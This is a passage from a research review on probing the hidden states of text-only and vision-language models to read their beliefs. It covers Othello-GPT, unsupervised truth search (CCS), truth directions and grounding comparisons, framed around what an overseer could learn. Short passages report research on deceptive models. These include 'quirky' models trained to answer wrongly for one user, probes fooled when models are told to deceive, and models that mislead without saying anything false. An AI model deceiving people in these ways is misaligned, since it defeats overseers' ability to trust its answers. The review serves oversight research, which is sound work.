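*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it in one measure. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and encodes each block with a probe trained on the earlier blocks. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. If two probes reach the same final accuracy, the one that learns from fewer examples produces a shorter message.

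Doing without labels removes one source of error but makes it harder to know what the readout has found. Burns and colleagues searched for truth without labels by using the consistency between a statement and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein object that other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", are consistent in the same way. Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common measures of how interpretable the features of vision autoencoders are. The measures correlated neither with one another nor with a score that the researchers had validated in a user study.

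Transfer and causal effect matter most to an overseer, who must read beliefs in situations where nobody has labels and needs the readings to reflect states that affect what the model does. Higher accuracy on familiar test data would be a much weaker reason to prefer a grounded model.

### Matching the models and the facts

A probe may do better on a VLM than on a text-only model because the VLM is larger or learned from more text, rather than because it learned from images. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable language models, so greater capability alone could make a model easier to read. A minimal pair removes most of these differences, if researchers use the same statements and the same kind of probe on both models.

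The prompts have to match too. Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a chat format shifted the level of their probe's readings but not the probe's direction, so they compared differences between readings instead of the readings themselves. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) states the general rule that results are comparable only if researchers measured the same thing, on the same cases, with the same instrument.

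Researchers can also present the same facts to one VLM in text and in images, for example by rendering a simulated scene and describing it from the same record. A difference in results between text and images may still have little to do with how the model stores facts. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey et al., 2025) found that VLMs were half as able to recall facts about something when they had to identify it from a picture instead of its name. A probe for such a fact could fail on the picture because the model never connected the picture with the facts it has stored. Image pairs like those of Theodoridis and colleagues avoid this problem for facts about the scene itself. With a robot model, researchers can also move an object and measure how far the readout moves with it.

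### Controls and baselines

Each model in a comparison needs its own controls. A randomly initialised copy of the model is a particularly important control for images, because even an untrained encoder can pass on some of the picture's layout.

A control task works only if it matches the shortcut the probe might take. The random word labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* test whether a probe has memorised words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in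 the main analysis did better than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. A similar control for images could shuffle labels among objects that appear in the same place.

Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random word labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe may learn random labels easily because the hidden states identify each word clearly, rather than because the probe is too powerful.

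Another baseline is a classifier that sees only the text of the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right before it had produced a word. Models do worse on questions about events after their training data ends, so a classifier can predict much of this from a year in the question. Kazei therefore measured how far the probe beat the best of four classifiers that had no access to the hidden states. For Qwen3-1.7B, on Kazei's own questions, this margin was about 3 points or less, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two public question sets, it was between 21 and 25 points, or 5.7 and 2.2 times Qwen's margin on the same sets. Kazei also warns that small positive margins can arise by chance, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline's is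 the best from only four classifiers.

Some probes clearly pass this kind of test. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe on the model's hidden states did significantly better than a classifier based on word statistics. For a VLM, the text-only baseline also measures how often someone could guess the answer without the picture.

### The Sparse Groundings audit

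Images also introduce shortcuts. To find out what a vision model represents about an object, researchers usually read the hidden states of the patches that cover it. *Sparse Groundings*, a 2026 benchmark, compares this object readout with two controls that use the same number of patches. The blank readout uses the same patch locations in an image with no content. The matched-background readout keeps the surrounding image but removes the object.

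A probe on the image encoder SigLIP 2 had to identify which cell of a 7 × 7 grid contained an object. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each cell, was 0.991 when it read the object's patches and 0.998 on the blank image used as a control. The probe could succeed without the object because the researchers' choice of patches revealed the location, and patches carry information about their own position. The blank control scored at least 0.978 on all eight representations in the benchmark, so high accuracy on this task is not evidence that an encoder represents where the object is.

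The audit also found that probes could recover an object's identity and attributes from patches outside the object, because encoders spread information across the image. On natural photographs, the object's own patches beat the strongest control for five of the six encoders. *Sparse Groundings* records each result on a "claim card" with the property, controls, method and verdict, rather than giving a model a single groundedness score. The resulting profiles matched performance on dividing images into regions and estimating depth, but not on telling similar species apart.

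### A worked example

Suppose researchers train probes on a text-only model and a VLM to tell whether a cup is on a table, and compare each probe with a baseline that uses only surface cues. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Probe | Surface baseline | Margin | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 88% | 80% | 8 points | 8/20 = 40% |
| VLM | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 2/10 = 20% |

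The VLM's probe has the higher score, but its baseline scores almost as high. Perhaps most cups in the pictures were on tables, so a classifier that detected a cup could guess that it was on a table. The text-only model's probe beats its baseline by a wider margin. If each percentage came from a separate sample of 500 cases, the 95% interval for that margin would be about 3.5 to 12.5 points. The VLM's would be about −1.5 to 5.5 points, which includes zero.

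This makes the VLM's score weaker evidence of a readable belief, but it doesn't show that the VLM's belief is harder to read. With a baseline of 90%, even a perfect probe could gain only 10 points. The researchers would need new test cases in which cups are on and off the table equally often and surface cues don't help predict which, so that both baselines fall to 50%. If the VLM's probe still scored 92% and the text-only model's fell to 70%, that would be better evidence that the VLM's belief is easier to read.

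## How well can beliefs be read out of text-only models?

A grounded model supports the hypothesis only if its beliefs are easier to read out than those of models trained on text alone. Researchers have tried to read two kinds of fact out of text-only models: the state of a world that the text describes, such as a game board, and whether a statement is true. Linear probes already do very well on simple facts of both kinds.

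### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records where each disc was placed but not its current colour, so someone has to replay the game to find that out.

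Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million lists of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc was one token. The training data did not include the board, the rules or which squares were neighbours. The model's top prediction was an illegal move in 93% of cases before training and 0.01% after. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy after excluding all games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

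They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% for probes on an untrained copy of the model. Slightly more complex probes, with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained copy. Probes of moderate size were less accurate on squares that had just changed state, or had not changed for a very long time, than on squares in between.

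To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed one square in the model's internal board. They adjusted the hidden state until the probe's output for that square matched the new colour, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited hidden states. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every missing or illegal move as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

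Li and colleagues concluded that the model's internal representation of the board had no simple linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found one in the same model by relabelling each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
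|---|---|---|
| Most common state of each square at that point in a game | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Both players follow the same rules, so to predict a legal move the model needs to represent only which discs belong to the player about to move. Let m be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour even if the hidden state contains both numbers. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would score about 76%, close to the 75% in the table.

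With the new labels, people could also edit the model's board by adding a direction to its hidden states. Adding the "mine" direction turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) confirmed in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the linear probe works, even on a single-layer version of the model. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda estimates that the core experiments took about 20 hours.

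The same model went from hard to easy to read without any change in its training. Comparisons between grounded and text-only models could mislead in a similar way, because the labels people choose may suit how one model represents the world but not how the other does.

The internal board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of a game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares, since most of those squares are then legal moves. Editing the board in late positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

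Othello-GPT is tiny by current standards. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same games. After training on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often slowed learning. After only 2,000 synthetic games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 49% of the time when trained from scratch and 74% when first trained on ordinary text.

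Yuan and Søgaard learned a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's, rather than probing for the board, and measured how similar the two sets were after the mapping. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the pair of models and the data. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but that is doubtful, since two models given the same moves could match partly because both encode how far the game has progressed. An overseer also cannot learn from a high similarity which squares are black.

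Othello is also an unusually easy case because the list of moves determines the whole board and contains no mistakes, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of what is true of a scene. Researchers have since built a model trained on board images as well as moves, but probes could hardly score higher on it, since linear probes already reach 99.6% without images. Any advantage from the images would have to show up elsewhere, for example if the probe needed fewer labelled examples.

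### Colour, space and the other senses

Models trained on ordinary text also pick up some of the structure of the physical world. The early evidence comes from old models. According to Li and colleagues, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a geometric connection between the hidden states of BERT, a text-only model from 2018, and a standard three-dimensional colour space in which similar colours lie close together.

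Patel and Pavlick (2022) studied directions and colours with prompts instead of probes. Text-only models in their study could extend spatial terms such as "left" and "right" to navigation problems, according to *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025). This is evidence about the models' answers, not about how easily a probe could find the same information.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures and events from the hidden states of Llama 2 models as the models processed the names. Text should be a good source of such facts, because people constantly write about which towns are near each other and what happened first. But a model may represent stored facts, such as where Paris is, without keeping track of the current situation, such as where someone has just moved a cup.

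A prompt can bring a text-only model's hidden states closer to those of a model trained on images or audio. Wang and colleagues gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures and sounds, with an instruction to "see" or "hear" what the caption described. Each model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its hidden states over that text. They compared these averages with the states of an image model given the pictures and an audio model given the sounds. They measured similarity by how many nearest neighbours two models had in common, as Huh and colleagues did in their work on the Platonic representation hypothesis.

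Telling the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, to "see" increased its match with the image model and reduced its match with the audio model, while telling it to "hear" did the opposite. One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a rice dish. Without a sensory instruction, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to "see", the model described fried rice and an omelette, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other dishes.

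The effect depended on the text the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues used only the hidden states from reading the prompt, adding a sensory instruction made the match worse. Replacing the sensory words in the continuation with neutral ones also reduced the match. So did adding ten random visual words to a caption, which suggests that the descriptions had to suit the scene. But a text-only model can describe only what such a scene typically looks like, not details of the particular photograph, such as whether the rice came with shrimp, so an overseer who probed these hidden states would be reading a plausible guess about the picture.

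Text appears to supply less information about how things look, sound and feel than about their abstract properties. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues (2025) that asked text-only models to rate words on many features. The models' ratings agreed best with people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and fell short on sensory and motor features. Ratings are outputs, so the models' hidden states may contain more information than the ratings show.

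### Searching for truth without labels

A truth probe trained on human labels may learn the labelers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by using contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels.

CCS starts from a yes-or-no question and writes out both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's hidden state for each version. They then subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two losses:

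consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards 0. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
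|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes". The last row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer, because the losses require only that the two versions have opposite values, whichever one is true. Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe both ways round and kept the better result, which takes some knowledge of the answers.

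Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when a prompt misled the model. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrong answers at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so this result is based on a single model.

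Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the two losses by detecting any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether they mention an animal, whatever the answers to the questions are. If h is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

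The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they used CCS to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In another, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Plots showed that the hidden states still contained the review's sentiment, though less prominently than the distraction, so the information was available but the search missed it.

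*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly repaired the method. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues grouped question pairs with similar hidden states, which tends to separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, and subtracted each group's averages. With random words in the prompts, this raised CCS's accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained with labels. They also failed to reproduce another of Farquhar and colleagues' results, in which the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. But their repair doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents someone else as knowing.

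Farquhar and colleagues' proof does not depend on the model having learned only from text. On a vision-language model, CCS could just as easily find whatever differs most between the pictures.

### Truth directions

A probe trained on labeled statements doesn't necessarily learn to detect truth. Some early probes trained this way failed on negated statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried to fix them with more training data. They added 550 negated statements about companies, along with the original versions of the scientific facts that were negated in the test. Accuracy on the negated facts was still at most 60%, up from at most 41%.

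Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem goes beyond negation, because a probe trained with labels can learn any feature that correlates with truth in its training data.

Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions became more general as models grew. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction. In both models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

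They also tested whether the models used these directions. They took the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements and added it to the hidden states of new false statements. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false statement "true" as confidently as it would a true one. For LLaMA-2-13B, the difference computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The direction from a standard linear probe, trained on the same data and similarly accurate at classifying statements, scored only 0.33. Two probes can therefore be similarly accurate even if the model's answers depend much more on one probe's direction than on the other's.

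Marks and Tegmark repeated the intervention with a direction that separates probable from improbable text. It scored 0.70, even though probes trained on that text were poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. This may be because truth and probability were closely correlated in the test statements, but Marks and Tegmark list the effect as an open question. Either way, the fact that a direction changes a model's answers about truth doesn't establish that the direction represents truth.

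### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues built 96 "quirky" models from eight language models and twelve datasets. These models answer correctly for Alice but make systematic errors for Bob.

On harder questions, their best probe recovered 75% of the gap between an average AUROC of 0.53 and one of 0.87. That means an AUROC of about 0.79, so the probe is less reliable than the 75% figure makes it sound. Results also varied widely by subject. The probe recovered 92% of the gap on sentiment but only 40% on science questions.

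CCS did worse. It recovered 54% when Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy questions, and 15% when they trained it on all the prompts, which is how people would use a method that needs no labels.

They had more success with a simpler goal. They recorded how the probes at all layers responded to Alice's easy questions, and flagged any prompt that produced an unusual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of untruthful behaviour. An overseer could use such a detector to learn that an answer needs checking, but not to find the correct answer.

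### Probing for truth in 2026

The truth experiments above date from 2022 to 2024, and both they and most of the models they used are now dated. In 2026, the main question is how widely a truth direction applies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that one model contains many truth directions, some that work across all subjects and others that work for only one. This could explain why some researchers found directions that transfer well, while others found that the directions for different tasks were almost perpendicular. If so, varied training data would help by steering a probe towards the more general directions. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of probes trained on one dataset fell by about 25% on others, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

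Poulis and colleagues show that studying a single layer can mislead. Bürger and colleagues (2024) had explained the trouble with negation by proposing that models use two directions, one for truth in general and one that flips when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the difference between true and false statements each direction accounted for. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. The pair of directions was therefore a stage in the model's processing, before the general direction became dominant.

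Counting, like arithmetic, makes truth readable only later in the network. Probes could classify "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" almost as early as a simple fact, probably because the model can check the two cities separately without counting. With five cities in the list, probes succeeded only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions work reliably mainly for facts the model recalls, and fail when it has to compute and store intermediate results.

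This matters for the comparison with grounded models, because a robot can't recall where a bowl is now and has to work it out from its camera. Othello-GPT also has to work out its board, and people can read that board out of the model almost perfectly, but the model learned only Othello. For general-purpose models, a fair test of grounding would use facts the model has to compute, such as where an object is after several moves. Facts about which country a city is in would leave a grounded model little room to do better than a text-only one.

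Other work questions what truth probes should measure. A probe with only two classes has to call every statement true or false, even if the model learned nothing about the subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions and propose one with more than two classes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites 2025 experiments in which researchers told models to deceive, and the probes tracked the instructed answers rather than the truth. Even a perfect truth probe would miss a model that misleads people without saying anything false, and Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models do this reliably.

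## Does training on images change how a model represents what it reads?

Training on images might make a model's beliefs easier to read even when the model is given only text. For example, a model that has learned from pictures of bowls on tables might represent the sentence "the bowl is on the table" more clearly than one that has learned only from text. Researchers can test this directly by giving the same text to both models in a minimal pair. Some have compared the models' answers, which are only indirect evidence about readability, and others have compared their hidden states.

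### Counting shapes from drawing code

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, measured models' behaviour and representations. They call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about pictures but handles text just as the original language model did. A strongly multimodal model also represents text differently because of its training on images, and does better on text problems that are easier to solve with a picture.

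Singh and colleagues ask models to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing of up to eight shapes. The model gets either the picture or the Python code that draws it. The code lists the end points of each line. For example, four lines connect the points (4.5, 0), (54.5, 0), (59, 55) and (0, 55). Their shape is a trapezium, because its top is 50 units long and its bottom is 59. The researchers shuffled the lines of all the shapes together, so a model has to work out which lines belong to the same shape. Models can often count the closed loops, but they need some estimate of the angles to tell a rectangle from a trapezium. An answer is correct only if both counts are right.

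The two minimal pairs were Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral-Nemo with Pixtral. Both VLMs did far better with the picture than with the code. With the code, they did about as well as their text-only partners, whether or not the prompt included three solved examples and whether or not the models could reason in writing first. Singh and colleagues left out a third pair, Vicuna and LLaVA, because LLaVA got only 6% of the drawings right even with the picture.

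They then trained two kinds of probe on the hidden states the models computed from the code. The first was a linear probe that predicted the number of rectangles or trapeziums, from 0 to 8. The second, a contrastive probe, tested whether the hidden states had a structure similar to an image model's. It used two linear maps, one for the language model's hidden states and one for vectors from DINOv2, an image model trained without text. Training adjusted the maps to bring each piece of code close to its own picture and push it away from the others. For code i, the loss is

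loss = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/0.5) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/0.5)]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between code i and picture j after the mapping, and the sum covers all the pictures in the batch. Suppose there are only two pictures. If the code's similarity is 0.9 to its own picture and 0.1 to the other, the loss is about 0.18. If both similarities are equal, it is about 0.69. The full loss also includes the same calculation in the other direction, from pictures to code. The probe's score is how often the closest of 256 candidates is the right one, so guessing would score 0.4%.

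Both kinds of probe did much better on the trained models than on randomly initialised copies, especially in the middle layers. But they usually did no better on the VLMs than on the text-only models, and sometimes did worse. The contrastive results were similar when Singh and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with SigLIP, an image model trained with text, and when they used ordinary photographs and captions instead of drawings and code.

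The linear probes may have relied on the length of the code rather than on information about shape. Every shape takes four lines of code, so the length reveals the total number of shapes, and a probe can use that total to predict the number of rectangles better than chance. Singh and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over all positions in the code, which could hide information stored at only a few of them. Even so, they treated both models in each pair the same way, and neither kind of probe showed an advantage from training on images.

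### Learning to represent code like a picture

Text training might already have given the models all the visual structure they could use. To test this, Singh and colleagues used self-distillation, in which one copy of a model learns to reproduce the hidden states of another copy. They started with two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The "teacher" received a picture and did not change during training. The "student" received only the code for that picture, and training adjusted its weights to bring its hidden states closer to the teacher's. They compared the two at a single position, the marker that opens the model's answer:

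loss = (1/Ld) Σₗ ‖ĥₛ,ₗ − ĥₜ,ₗ‖²

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in each hidden state, and ĥₛ,ₗ and ĥₜ,ₗ are the student's and teacher's hidden states at layer l, each scaled to length 1. Neither copy was told to count shapes, and the training data contained no counts.

The student usually counted shapes from code better than both the original VLM and its text-only partner. It kept an advantage on drawings of up to eight shapes, although it had trained on drawings of at most four. The gains were smaller when the prompt included solved examples. Its other abilities declined slightly, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 72.5% to 70.1%.

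Probes were also more accurate on the student at every layer tested, and its hidden states were easier to match with those of an image model not used in the training. So training can make visual facts easier to read from a model's hidden states for text, even though ordinary training on images did not do so here. However, Singh and colleagues caution that training on this kind of code could have made the probes more accurate by itself. Training a student on the same code without the teacher's picture-based states would help show how much the pictures contributed. The experiment also used only one artificial task, so an overseer could not assume that the method would make a robot model's beliefs about a kitchen easier to read.

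### Turning around in a room

Image training helped more on a task about viewpoint. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) generated 19,591 short texts that describe someone turning around in a room. Each text has two to five turns and names the object in view before the first turn and after every turn but the last. In one example, the person starts facing a plate, turns 90 degrees left and sees a faucet, then turns 180 degrees right and sees a wardrobe. They make a full turn back to the wardrobe, then turn 90 degrees left, so they face the plate again. When asked what the person sees after the last turn, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "unknown", which is correct only when the text has not named the object in the final direction. Human volunteers correctly answered every question they were given.

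This table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without reasoning and then with it. Of these pairs, Yang and colleagues tested only the Qwen3 ones with reasoning.

| Pair | Text-only, direct | VLM, direct | Text-only, reasoning | VLM, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 41.9 | 48.7 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.8 | 59.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3, 4B | 33.7 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 41.0 | 59.2 | 52.1 | 63.2 |
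| Qwen3, 32B | 53.1 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 96.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on images improves spatial reasoning about text. The VLM scored higher in most of these pairs, but in the larger Qwen2.5 pair the text-only model scored 13 points higher. The text-only model also scored slightly higher in the smallest Qwen3 pair when the models reasoned first. The reasoning scores may be misleading, because Yang and colleagues stopped the reasoning after 1,024 tokens. On questions with five turns, the text-only Qwen3-32B scored 56% when it answered immediately and 39% when it reasoned first.

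Linear probes trained on the hidden states after each turn identified the direction and angle of the latest turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text states both. Probes for the direction the person was now facing were less accurate, because the model has to work this out by adding up the turns. In the main comparison, the facing direction was easier to decode from Qwen2.5-VL-7B than from LLaMA2-7B.

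These two models differ in more than training on images. They come from different companies, and LLaMA2-7B scored only 18.9% on the task, while Qwen2.5-7B, the VLM's text-only counterpart, scored 41.9%. The difference between the probes could therefore reflect a better language model rather than training on images. Yang and colleagues also probed Qwen2.5-7B and three other models and describe the results as consistent, but they present those results only as curves and do not directly compare Qwen2.5-7B with the VLM. This makes their evidence that training on images makes orientation easier to decode much weaker than their evidence about the models' answers.

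In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, orientation became easier to decode up to about layer 20 and then harder. To find out what happened in the later layers, Yang and colleagues studied attention heads, which move information between positions. They replaced one head's activity with its activity on a prompt in which the last turn went the other way, and measured how much the answer changed. Only a few heads had much effect, most of them after layer 20. One attended to all the possible answers, and others mainly to the answer the model chose. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to link the direction it has worked out with the object in that direction. A probe in the middle layers could therefore decode the right orientation even when the model names the wrong object.

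### Words for things people can sense

If seeing helps a model represent the physical world, the effects should show up in how it handles words such as "rough" or "apple". Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 30 models in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), using a benchmark with separate tasks for representation and behaviour.

The representation task uses 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passes a set if its vector for the first word is closer to the synonym's vector than to the antonym's. For most of the language models and VLMs, the researchers took the vectors from the last layer and averaged them over three sentences. Image training made little difference to the newer models' scores. Mistral-7B scored 67.1% and its VLM 66.8%, while Vicuna-7B scored 57.6% and its VLM 58.5%. The older BERT scored 72.2%,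 the highest of any model tested, and its vision-trained version scored only 64.2%. But CLIP, whose text encoder was trained jointly with its image encoder, did best on visual words, with 75.4%.

Many of the errors came from spelling or word frequency. For example, most models placed "unwrinkled" closer to "wrinkled" than to "smooth". A linear probe might still work on a model that fails this task. The distance between two words depends on everything their vectors encode, including spelling, but a probe could isolate a direction for roughness.

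The behaviour task has 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin or which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation. Across four pairs, the VLMs scored only 2.3 points higher on average than their text-only partners. All the models did worse on the visual questions than on those about sound, touch, taste and smell, while people found both kinds about equally easy. The researchers suggest that a model trained on captioned still pictures learns the surface appearance of objects but not what happens when someone folds or turns them.

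Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, found that small BERT-type models trained on images matched human data less closely than text-only ones. For pairs drawn from 320 nouns, they correlated similarity in each model's representations with similarity in people's ratings of the nouns on 48 aspects of experience, such as vision and hand movement. The correlation was 0.52 for SimCSE, a text-only model, and 0.45 for MCSE, its image-trained counterpart. The text-only models also matched recordings of people's brain activity better. Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that the ratings may capture fairly abstract features, while the image-trained models learn lower-level ones.

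### Concrete and abstract words

In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared the text-only Llama 3.1 with the Llama 3.2 vision models at two sizes to see whether image training helped most with concrete language. They scored each question's concreteness by averaging people's ratings of its words, with "apple" rated high and "justice" low.

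The vision models scored higher than their text-only counterparts on seven tests that used only text, with 77.5% against 68.0% for the smaller pair and 85.5% against 78.8% for the larger. Their advantage was greater on more concrete questions, but one test, PIQA, may have inflated that result. PIQA offers two answers to each question about everyday physical tasks, so guessing should score about 50%, but the smaller text-only model scored only 35.3%. This suggests that it had trouble with the answer format rather than with physics. The smaller vision model scored 71.9% on PIQA, by far its largest gain over the text-only model. On the other six tests, it gained between about 3 and 13 points.

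Roy and colleagues also compared the models' representations by averaging each word's hidden states in the last layer, grouping the words by concreteness and measuring how far apart the words in each group were. Words in the same group were closer together in the vision models. The main analysis used a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, but the result also held for the original vectors in the smaller pair of models. The average distance between the most concrete words was 0.57 in the text-only model and 0.50 in the vision model.

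A probe for concreteness depends on how separate the groups of words are, so tighter groups don't necessarily make concreteness easier to read. In the vision model's original vectors, the groups of abstract words were also tighter than in the text-only model, and the most concrete group was closer to its nearest neighbouring group. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much closer words are to their own group than to the next one. It was near zero for every group in both models, and for the most concrete words it was slightly higher in the text-only model (0.078 against 0.065). The vision model's words were closer together overall, but concrete and abstract words were not clearly better separated.

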